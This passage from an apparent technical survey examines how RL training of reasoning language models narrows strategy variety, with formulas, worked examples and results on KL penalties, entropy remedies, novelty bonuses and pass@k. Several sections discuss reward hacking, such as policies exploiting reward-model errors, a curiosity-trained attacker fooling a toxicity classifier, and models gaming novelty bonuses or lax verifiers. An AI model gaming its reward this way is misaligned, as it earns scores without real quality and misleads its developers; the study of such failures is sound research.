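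In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that the objective's optimum is a policy concentrated on one kind of solution. Part of their argument is that the optimum preserves any imbalance in the base model. If B starts at 0.0002 instead of 0.05, no choice of $\beta$ raises it above about 0.001. This explains why the optimum can be lopsided, but not why a trained model would lose strategies that its base model had.

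Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With $\beta$ = 0.001, if one answer earns 0.01 more reward than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The 4 to 1 ratio holds only if A and B earn exactly the same reward, and a slight length penalty could be enough to eliminate the longer answer.

### How the rarer strategy disappears anyway

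Many training runs use a very small KL penalty or none. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good. A policy that uses only A scores 1, and so does one that splits evenly between A and B. The objective includes no reward for keeping B, so what happens to B depends on the details of training.

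Restoring the KL penalty helps preserve variety but can lower accuracy. In a toy problem with 100 actions, including two separate groups of rewarded ones, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that GRPO kept both groups at every positive KL weight they tried. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety declines continuously without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. The table shows why accuracy falls, since the optimal policy at $\beta$ = 0.5 still gives wrong answers 29% of the time. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a KL weight of 0.04 delayed collapse in GRPO, but accuracy was much lower than with the paper's proposed method.

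Song and colleagues note that the usual estimate of the KL term in GRPO gives a biased gradient, so even training with a KL penalty doesn't move the model exactly toward the optimum in the formula.

The path of optimization favours A too, even without sampling noise. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that has one adjustable score per outcome and follows the exact gradient of average reward. The ratio of two outcomes then changes according to

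$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A a_A - p_B a_B$$

where $a$ is an outcome's reward minus the current average. In the example, both strategies have $a$ = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the right-hand side is 0.75 × (0.20 − 0.05), or about 0.11. It is positive, so A pulls ahead at once, and its growing probability makes it pull ahead further.

Solving these equations for the example, with all wrong answers counted as one outcome, gives a ratio of A's probability to B's of about 16 to 1 once the model is right 90% of the time. At 99%, the ratio is about 51 to 1, and B's probability has fallen from its initial 5% to 1.9%.

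For equally rewarded answers, this collapse depends on the optimization algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues call it unavoidable under any algorithm. The natural gradient, a variant that measures step size by how much the policy's probabilities change, would raise the log-probabilities of A and B equally in this simple setting and keep their ratio at 4 to 1. A real model's strategies also share parameters, so reinforcing A may make B more likely as well. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards 4 to 1, but only weakly at a weight of 0.001.

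Small groups of rollouts make matters worse. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing a single example of a given rare strategy. If the policy succeeds with probability $\mu$ in total and uses the rare strategy correctly with probability $\tau$, the chance for a group of $N$ rollouts is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

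The formula takes the probability that the rare strategy is absent from a group and subtracts the cases in which all the rollouts are right or all are wrong, since those produce no update. For B, with $\mu$ = 0.25 and $\tau$ = 0.05, the result is 56% for groups of eight, so more than half of these groups reinforce A without containing an example of B. The figure is 30% for groups of two, which often produce no update, and 19% for groups of 32, which usually contain B.

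In every such group, B becomes less likely relative to A. Plyusov and colleagues show that the probability of the unsampled correct answers can even fall while the total probability of a correct answer rises. They simulated a policy over 128,000 outputs, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability rose at every group size, but runs with medium-sized groups lost most of their initial variety. Lochab and colleagues found that even a policy that began with equal probabilities for its correct outputs collapsed onto one of them, and chance in the early samples determined which one.

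Theory therefore predicts that a batch bonus is useful in capability training. If the bonus can distinguish A from B, it gives extra reward to whichever is scarce, which works against the drift. But it can only reward what the policy samples, so it has to act early. Once B's probability has fallen to 0.1%, a group of eight samples contains B less than 1% of the time, and the bonus almost never applies.

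A method that doesn't measure novelty may have the same effect. Plyusov and colleagues shrink the update on problems that most rollouts in the group already solve. With eight rollouts per problem, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. A novelty bonus therefore needs to outperform a correction like this one, which adds little compute, as well as plain GRPO.

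### When almost every rollout fails

The case for a novelty bonus looks strongest on problems the model hardly ever solves. A toxicity classifier gives graded scores, so an attacker can learn from a failed attack that scored higher than others. A program that checks a final answer usually returns only 0 or 1. At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail in about 92% (0.99⁸) of groups of eight, and plain GRPO learns nothing from those groups. With a bonus, almost every group produces an update.

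The strength of that update depends on whether the bonus is added before or after GRPO scales the rewards. Suppose eight rollouts are all wrong and earn 0, except that the most unusual one gets a bonus of 0.01. If the bonus is added before scaling, the mean is 0.00125 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033, so the unusual rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct rollout would get among seven wrong ones. Song and colleagues avoid this by adding their bonus after scaling, so a small bonus stays small.

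The larger difficulty is that nothing directs this update towards the right answer. Undirected search can still work if there are few answers to try. Song and colleagues found that their models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over many samples. If the right answer is among them, moving away from answers already tried searches for it by elimination.

A count-based bonus is a clumsy way to eliminate wrong answers, though. The checker identifies a wrong answer the first time the model gives it, yet a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ is still 0.5 after four visits. Song and colleagues suspect that these repeat visits hurt the model on new problems. They also prove that a small set of possible answers doesn't guarantee an easy search. In the worst case, the search can be as hard as trying every line of reasoning separately, unless learning from one line of reasoning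 carries over to others that end in the same answer.

How much a novelty bonus could add depends on the policy's success rate. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of rollouts, a hundred visits to that problem with eight rollouts each will almost certainly produce a correct answer without a bonus. At one in 100,000, the same 800 rollouts have about a 0.8% chance of producing one. A bonus would be most valuable there, but the policy would also have to change the most without any reward from correct answers to guide it.

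Song and colleagues observed that training on solved problems also makes a model's answers to unsolved ones less varied, even though the unsolved ones provide no signal of their own. A bonus might have the more modest benefit of limiting this loss of variety, leaving the model with a better chance of eventually solving those unsolved problems.

### How a bonus moves the optimum

A permanent bonus $b(y)$ changes the objective, and so it changes the policy that training aims for:

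$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{(R(y)+b(y))/\beta}$$

In the example with $\beta$ = 0.5, a bonus of 0.5 for strategy B multiplies its weight by $e$. The optimal probabilities become about 0.46 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.23 for wrong answers. To make A and B equally likely, B needs a bonus of $\beta \ln 4$, or about 0.69. The probabilities are then 0.40 for each strategy and 0.20 for wrong answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues base their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, on this calculation. The method picks a good answer to which the base model assigns high probability, then raises the reward of other good answers just enough to make them as probable as the first at the optimum. The shift is deliberate and applies only to answers that have already passed a quality test.

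A novelty bonus normally has no such test, so unusual wrong answers also earn it. Suppose a wrong answer has the same base probability as B, 0.05, and earns a permanent bonus while A earns none. At $\beta$ = 0.5, the wrong answer becomes more likely than A once the bonus exceeds 1.69. At $\beta$ = 0.001, the threshold is barely above 1. If someone used Hong and colleagues' reward weights in mathematics training, the two novelty terms in the curiosity reward could together outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Giving the bonus only to correct answers prevents this, but it also removes the signal on problems the model never solves.

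Entropy bonuses have a similar weakness. With no KL penalty and an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$, the optimal policy gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{R(y)/\tau}$, so wrong outputs always keep some probability. Lochab and colleagues state that a small enough bonus makes it optimal to spread probability evenly over the correct answers and give wrong ones none, but this is strictly true only in the limit as $\tau$ goes to zero. At $\tau = 0.1$, each correct output is about 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one, but if there are a million wrong outputs for every correct one, the policy will still be wrong about 98% of the time. Lochab and colleagues decided against a general entropy bonus because it can favour incorrect outputs, and instead used a penalty that acts only among correct ones.

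A bonus that fades to zero restores the original objective and its optimum. However, its effect becomes negligible only once the bonus is small compared with $\beta$. If the bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $\beta$ is 0.5, the bonus shrinks to the size of $\beta$ after four visits. If $\beta$ is 0.001, that takes a million visits, far more than a typical run makes to any one problem. A bonus that fades in principle can therefore still distort the policy when training stops, unless its weight is very small or the developer reduces it on a schedule.

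When the bonus does fade completely, any lasting benefit must come from the path training took. With a KL penalty, the policy should drift back towards a 4 to 1 ratio of A to B. Without one, the bonus may have led the policy to a correct strategy it would otherwise have missed, but as soon as the bonus is gone, the more common strategy again tends to pull ahead.

Exploration and KL penalties are at least compatible. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that explores by estimating the value of uncertain options optimistically, and proves that its total shortfall against the regularized optimum grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. This guarantee covers how quickly the learner approaches the optimum, which may itself favour some strategies heavily over others.

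A batch bonus doesn't fade, because it depends on the current outputs rather than the history. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested one whose novelty measure closely tracked strategies. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model had to find paths through a graph, where different routes ran through different concepts, such as birds or fruits. Each rollout earned extra reward according to how many others in its group used entirely different concepts. GRPO with this reward found clearly more kinds of route than plain GRPO, and both runs had a KL penalty.

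Math problems rarely come with such a clean label. The bonuses from Song and colleagues compare final answers, so they treat adding the first ten odd numbers by pairing and by squaring as the same solution, because both give 100. Although a bonus of this kind can encourage a model to search among different answers, it can't stop one correct method from displacing another.

### Novelty and errors in the reward

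All of this assumes that the reward is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a learned reward model is most accurate on outputs like those in its training data, and that optimization can move a policy towards outputs that were rare or absent there. A novelty bonus adds an incentive to produce such outputs. The policy can then end up exploiting the reward model's errors, as happened with the curiosity-trained attacker whose prompts mostly fooled the toxicity classifier.

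Uncertainty about the reward can justify either a bonus or a penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula for both:

$$\tilde r = \pm\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\pm r/\beta}\right]$$

The expectation is over the possible values of the true reward $r$. Suppose an answer is equally likely to deserve 0 or 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Its effective reward is 0.72 with plus signs and 0.28 with minus signs. An answer known to deserve 0.5 gets 0.5 with either choice of signs. An explorer uses the plus signs to seek uncertain answers, and a developer worried about reward hacking (high scores without real quality) uses the minus signs to avoid them.

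*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) makes the same reversal with random network distillation, a standard curiosity method from 2018. The method uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns every input into a list of numbers. The other trains to reproduce those numbers on the inputs that the learner meets. Its prediction error falls on familiar inputs and stays high on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as a novelty bonus.

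Yu and colleagues subtract the error instead of adding it, and call this caution. They also replace the random network with the reward model's internal features, so the error measures how unusual a response is in terms of those features. They train the second network once, on a language model's ordinary responses to grade-school math problems, and then keep it fixed.

They tested the penalty by sampling up to 512 responses per problem from a three-billion-parameter model and keeping the one with the highest score. With the reward model alone, accuracy on grade-school problems peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples, because a larger pool contains more responses that exploit the reward model. Adding the penalty raised the peak to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% at 512 samples. On a much harder set of reasoning tasks, accuracy dropped to 1.7% with the reward model alone but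 was 22.1% with the penalty alone, which suggests that the reward model was making selection worse.

Ordinary random network distillation, used as a penalty, was much less effective. At its best weight it ended at 74.9%, with a lower peak than the reward model alone, so the features used to define novelty matter a great deal. Part of the success may also come from enforcing the expected format. In one printed example, the penalty demotes a long, wrong answer that did not state its result in the required format. The experiment only selected among responses from a fixed model, whereas a policy in training might learn to produce errors that look familiar.

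*Caution* needs typical responses but no list of known exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead adds penalties for exploits as they appear during training. In counselling and creative-writing tasks, this allowed longer training and gave better responses. Retraining the reward model on the exploits it had missed didn't prevent reward hacking. The method can penalize an exploit only after the policy has found it, and a novelty bonus would presumably help the policy find new exploits faster.

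An exact verifier weakens this objection considerably. If a program compares the final answer with the known one, an unusual wrong answer still earns 0 for correctness. The policy has no uncertain reward to exploit, and trying an answer once is enough to determine its value.

A model can still exploit the measure of novelty. For example, it could repeat the same reasoning and write a different final answer each time to collect the bonus. Song and colleagues guard against this by excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so that only the reasoning before them changes. A bonus based on embeddings also relies on a learned component, and the policy can learn to produce outputs whose embeddings differ when their substance does not.

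A verifier can also check the final answer exactly without checking the method. A solution that wrongly counts nine odd numbers, then makes a second mistake that brings the total to 100, earns full reward and a novelty bonus. Software tests have a similar gap because they cover only some of the inputs a program will receive.

Such gaps matter most on the hardest problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the checker accepts one in 1,000 bad solutions. About ten of every eleven accepted solutions will then be bad, and training will reinforce them along with the good one. On a problem that the model solves half the time, only about one in 1,000 solutions accepted by the same checker would be bad.

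## Measurements of the variety that reasoning training removes

In theory, training by reward can make a common strategy displace a rarer one that works just as well. We can't tell from training logs whether this happens in real reasoning models, because policy entropy combines variety in strategy, wording and mistakes. The reasons entropy falls are clearer, and several methods now maintain it without measuring novelty, so a novelty bonus is worth adding only if it works better than those methods.

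### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a sharp early fall in entropy in run after run, and performance levelled off as the entropy ran out. Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025) gives the scale. Eleven models from four families, trained without a KL penalty, lost 73% of their entropy in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, and made 76% of their eventual gain in the same period. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$ with

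$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling of $b - a$. They conclude that training buys performance with entropy and stops improving when the entropy is gone. This is only a correlation, since both quantities change as training proceeds. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting evidence, including a method that improved performance by deliberately minimizing entropy.

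The mechanism is easier to pin down than the law. At each step the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose an update changes the logit of token $a$ by $\Delta z_a$. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the effect on entropy in three steps: find how entropy responds to each logit, multiply by the change in that logit, and add up over the tokens. The slope for token $a$ is $-\pi_a(\log \pi_a + H)$, and the sum comes to

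$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\; \Delta z_a\big)$$

Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the natural gradient, which changes each logit in proportion to the token's advantage. Entropy then falls when the likelier tokens also have higher advantages.

Suppose a model is choosing the first word of its solution to the odd-number problem from three possible words. A word's advantage is its success rate minus the average success rate of 65%. The fifth column is the word's log-probability minus the average log-probability, and the last column multiplies this difference by the word's probability and advantage.

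| First word | Probability | Success rate | Advantage | Log-probability gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.6 | 80% | +0.15 | +0.39 | 0.035 |
| Square | 0.3 | 50% | −0.15 | −0.31 | 0.014 |
| Add | 0.1 | 20% | −0.45 | −1.40 | 0.063 |

The contributions add up to a covariance of 0.112. If the update moves each logit by a tenth of its advantage, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.0112, and recomputing the probabilities gives 0.0113. Suppose instead that "Add" succeeds 90% of the time and the other two words 50%. The covariance becomes −0.056, and the same kind of update raises entropy. Reward increases variety when the better option is the rarer one, but Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

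More than half of the covariance in the table comes from "Add", a rare word that usually leads to a wrong answer. Entropy therefore falls partly because the model learns to avoid a bad opening, which is desirable.

Measurements from real training support the formula. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance matched the entropy changes. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, got the direction of the entropy change right in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7% in its size. Their calculation compares the logits at the two checkpoints, so it supports the formula above but not the further step from logits to advantages, which the remedies rely on. That step treats every logit as a separate parameter, but in a real network an update to one token also changes the logits of others.

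### Remedies that act on entropy directly

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that single out a few tokens with high covariance scores. A token's score is its log-probability minus the average log-probability, multiplied by its advantage minus the average advantage. With the settings given in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Clip-Cov leaves two in every 10,000 tokens out of the update, chosen at random from those that score between 1 and 5. In a batch of 256 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, that is about 51 tokens. KL-Cov instead gives the highest-scoring 0.02% of tokens a KL penalty for moving away from their previous probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists a weight of 1 for this penalty, a thousand times the weight in the curiosity objective for red teaming, though it applies to very few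 tokens.

Cui and colleagues published their results in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library. Once entropy under plain GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. KL-Cov also raised the average score over seven mathematics tests from GRPO's 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Clip-Cov reached 40.4% and 50.3%. Clip-Cov also worked in the search agent described in *What Broke & Why*, where entropy fell only from about 0.73 to 0.64 over a real run.

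A simpler remedy changes the limits on clipping. With a limit of 20% in both directions, training stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen from 1% to about 1.2%, until the model draws new rollouts. A token at 90% can rise to 99% without reaching the limit, so the upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens. Clip-higher, the usual form of asymmetric clipping, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found on mathematics that removing only the upper limit raised entropy, while removing only the lower one reduced it. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in individual tokens. Most updates stopped at the upper limit would have raised entropy, and most of those stopped at the lower limit would have reduced it.

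In Cui and colleagues' tests of the 32-billion-parameter model, clip-higher raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, from 21.8% to 35.6%. This gain was nearly as large as KL-Cov's and required changing only one setting. But the model's score on MATH-500, a set of easier problems, fell from 84.2% to 77.2%.

Xu and colleagues' own method, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), estimates for each token whether its update will raise or lower entropy. It multiplies the first group of updates by $1+\lambda$ and the second by $1-\lambda$, with

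$$\lambda = \frac{D - U}{D + U}$$

where $D$ is the total predicted decrease in entropy in the batch and $U$ the total predicted increase. If $D$ is 3 and $U$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. OPEFO also updates the model only once per batch of rollouts, so every update uses fresh samples, whereas their standard GRPO makes eight updates per batch.

OPEFO averaged 52.4% over six mathematics tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 50.7% for Clip-Cov, 50.5% for KL-Cov, 49.8% for clip-higher, 47.8% for an ordinary entropy bonus and 45.5% for standard GRPO. GRPO with one update per batch scored 50.1%, so fresh samples alone account for two thirds of OPEFO's gain over standard GRPO. Entropy still collapsed with one update per batch, just as it did under standard GRPO.

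The balancing is unlikely to explain the remaining 2.3 points. $\lambda$ was never negative and averaged 0.001 over training, so it typically changed an update by about a tenth of a percent. Fixing $\lambda$ at that average gave 49.8%, which is no improvement on the 50.1% that the main table reports for the version with fresh samples. The paper presents it as an improvement only because its ablation table repeats standard GRPO's scores in that version's row. Xu and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the test sets, which inflates every method's score, especially for methods with noisy results.

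An ordinary entropy bonus applies to every token, including those that finish a word or close a bracket. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the bonus on positions where more than one next token is plausible. It scores each position by how evenly the model spreads its probability over the plausible next tokens and how close the top two are. An even split between two tokens scores 1.3, and a 90–10 split scores about 0.53. PAEC weights the bonus towards roughly the highest-scoring fifth of positions, and adds a penalty only when entropy at these positions drops below a set fraction of its starting value.

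With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PAEC scored 41.6% under majority voting, which takes the most common of several sampled answers as the model's answer. GRPO scored 35.5% and an adaptive entropy bonus 38.7%. Removing either the position weights or the penalty lowered PAEC's score by about three points. PAEC and the adaptive bonus had nearly the same average accuracy per sample (32.7% against 32.4%), and PAEC's majority-voting lead on the 2024 AIME was two problems out of 30. Majority voting also favours a model whose samples agree, so it is a poor test of variety, but Yang and colleagues also report higher pass@k on two of the tests.

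The tokens with high weights in their example include "Therefore", "Since" and "Let". These often appear where an argument changes direction, but PAEC also counts a choice between "Since" and "Because" as an open decision. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure how much a token affects the rest of the solution.

### The dispute over pass@k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models over hundreds of samples per problem. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with few samples, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems within 128 samples than its trained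 version. In another run, the share of training problems solved with one sample (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 samples (pass@256) fell.

The base model's lead over hundreds of tries doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On hard competition problems, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where a solution must pass every test.

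Yue and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that the reasoning of trained models was already present in their base models. On the 2024 AIME, the problems the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. They also used perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability per token, to measure how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. The solutions looked like ones the base model would readily write. This second piece of evidence is weak because it covers only two problems with 16 solutions each, and because an average can hide a rare step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in 10,000, it raises the perplexity by less than 1%, even if that token begins the idea that solves the problem.

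The choice of algorithm made little difference. All six algorithms left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight helped slightly, as expected if small groups often miss rare strategies. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty pulls the policy back towards the base model. In contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

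As of 2026, the narrowing looks common but not inevitable. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on grade-school mathematics and compared them with their base models on a range of tests. The models trained with GRPO scored below their base models on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. The researchers also trained the same base models with evolution strategies, a method that scores many randomly altered copies of a model and moves the model towards the alterations that did well. This raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 above the base models' averages, though GRPO gained more on pass@1. Both methods used the same rewards and about the same amount of computation, so training on a right-or-wrong reward doesn't necessarily reduce a model's coverage.

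*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) goes further and answers yes to Yue and colleagues' question, for training that controls which problems the model is given and when. But a higher pass@32 than the base model's, such as Ba and colleagues found, doesn't establish that training created new abilities. Training can also raise pass@32 by increasing the chance of a solution that the base model already finds, for example from once in 200 attempts to once in 20.

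### Variety lost on solved problems

Training may produce correct solutions that the finished model no longer produces, so testing only the finished model can miss them. Song and colleagues therefore compared the samples drawn during training with an equal number from the base model. For example, a run that draws 16 rollouts per problem in each of 20 passes through the data makes 320 attempts at each problem, so a fair comparison uses 320 samples per problem from the base model. They tested two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, on sets of 7,500 easier and 3,840 harder problems.

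The training runs solved problems faster than the base model at first, but they later slowed down and in the end had solved fewer problems than the base model had with the same number of samples. This is surprising because a problem that a run has never solved gives GRPO no advantage to learn from. If problems were independent of one another, training would not change the model's chance of solving an unsolved problem, and the runs could never fall behind the base model.

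Song and colleagues counted the different final answers each problem had received so far, treating mathematically equivalent answers as one. On problems that had not yet been answered correctly, the training runs had produced fewer different answers than the base model. Since those problems supplied no learning signal, the loss of variety must have spread from the solved ones. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation.

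The count of different answers is weaker evidence of lost variety than the count of solved problems. Fewer different wrong answers could partly mean fewer careless mistakes. The training runs and the base model also leave different problems unsolved, and some problems lead to more kinds of wrong answer than others. But greater care alone wouldn't make a model solve fewer problems.

Song and colleagues designed their count-based bonuses, which derive from the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) method in classical exploration, in response to this loss.

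### Splitting entropy into its parts

Yu and colleagues give an exact account of why total entropy is ambiguous. A simplified version, which assumes that every correct answer comes from sound reasoning, is

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{failed}} + p\,\big(H_{\text{strategy}} + H_{\text{wording}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy over whole solutions and $p$ is the probability that a solution is correct. The term $h(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the solution will be correct. The other terms measure the variety among failed solutions, the variety of strategies among correct ones, and the variety of wording within a strategy. The full version adds terms for solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

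A hypothetical example shows how the total can mislead. The base model solves a problem 25% of the time and fails in 1,000 equally likely ways. In its solutions, it uses the pairing strategy four times as often as the squaring strategy, and it words each in 50 equally likely ways. Training could produce either model A or model B, which both succeed 90% of the time and fail in the same 1,000 ways. Model A keeps both strategies, with the same proportions and wordings. Model B keeps only pairing but words it in 100 ways.

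| Part of the entropy | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Failed solutions | 5.18 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Strategies | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Wording | 0.98 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| Total | 6.85 | 4.99 | 5.16 |

Model B has higher entropy than model A, although it has lost a strategy that model A keeps. Both have far less entropy than the base model, mainly because they fail less often.

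Yu and colleagues then trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using six objectives: GRPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, DAPO (which combines clip-higher with other changes), and two other GRPO variants, EP-GRPO and GTPO. A language model grouped correct solutions by strategy, and human reviewers audited the groupings. The strategy measure is the exponential of the strategy entropy. It equals 2 for two equally common strategies, about 1.65 for the 4 to 1 mixture above, and 1 for a single strategy. Retention is the trained model's value on this measure as a percentage of the base model's. The other columns give accuracy with one answer per problem and pass@64, both as percentages on MATH-500.

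| | Accuracy, 3B | Pass@64, 3B | Retention, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Pass@64, 7B | Retention, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
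| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Every objective reduced the variety of strategies, usually by less than 12%. Pass@64 changed little except under GTPO. Four of the six objectives raised it slightly above the base model's score for the smaller model, but none did for the larger one. The narrowing is much milder than Yue and colleagues found, but 64 samples are fewer than they used, and scores above 90% leave little room for differences.

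Entropy did not predict accuracy. GTPO's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet its accuracy with the larger model was within a point of GRPO's. With the smaller model, Clip-Cov had the highest accuracy despite ending with one of the lowest entropies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. With the larger model, Clip-Cov's solutions grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The table shows its last results before this failure.

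Failed solutions had higher average token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. The same was true when Yu and colleagues compared successes and failures on the same problems, although for two models the difference was within the margin of error. A method that keeps entropy high may therefore preserve uncertainty mostly in failed solutions.

Objectives with higher retention tended to have higher pass@64. The two rankings matched exactly among the five objectives with complete results at the larger model size, and their rank correlation was 0.81 among the six at the smaller size. Yu and colleagues call this association exploratory. It rests on one run per objective, two sizes from a single model family and one pass through a small training set. Many of the differences in pass@64 are under one point, so a second random seed could reorder several rows of the table.

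### More entropy is not better exploration

Several experiments changed entropy and coverage separately. In one, Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's coverage, measured by pass@k, improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at every $k$.

Xu and colleagues' entropy bonus raised entropy during training, eventually uncontrollably, and had the lowest pass@32 of any method on all four of their tests. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 50.1%, compared with 59.8% for plain GRPO. GRPO with fresh samples reached 61.3%, ahead of both Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, even though its entropy had collapsed. At least one of the bonus's AIME figures is suspect, because its pass@k falls from 46.9% with eight samples to 43.9% with 16, and more samples from the same model shouldn't lower it. The pass@k tables also leave out the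 base model, so they compare the methods with each other but don't show whether any of them preserved the base model's coverage.

Very low entropy can still be a bad sign, as with GTPO, which had the lowest pass@64 and the lowest retention at both sizes. But a rise in entropy after adding a novelty bonus is almost no evidence of exploration, because more wordings or more kinds of mistake would also raise it. Developers should compare the bonus with KL-Cov and GRPO on fresh samples and on results other than entropy.

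Pass@k is easier to measure because it needs only a checker and many samples, but it doesn't distinguish model A from model B in the example above. Both succeed 90% of the time, so both have a pass@64 of almost 100% on that problem, whether or not they still use squaring. Pass@k also depends on the number of samples and, for agents, the number of turns, so a variant called PASS@(k,T) accounts for both.

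A count of distinct correct strategies would distinguish those two models, but someone has to decide what counts as a different strategy. A judge that treats pairing numbers from the outside in as a different method from averaging the first and last numbers and multiplying by ten will find more variety in the same solutions than a judge that treats them as one method. Yu and colleagues' human audit reduces this problem, and EliteReplay, an archive method for reasoning, has its own strategy metrics. The count also covers only problems that the model solves, so a model that can no longer solve a hard problem may still show no loss of strategies on the rest.

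Drawing the same number of samples from each model can also distort the count. If a base model solves a problem 5% of the time and its trained version 90%, 64 samples from each will contain about three correct solutions from the base model and 58 from the trained one. Three solutions can show at most three strategies, so the base model's variety will look smaller than it is, and the trained model may seem to have kept or even added strategies when it has lost some. Comparing equal numbers of correct solutions removes this bias, but at a 5% success rate, collecting 58 from the base model takes about 1,160 samples.

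## Training experiments with novelty bonuses on reasoning tasks

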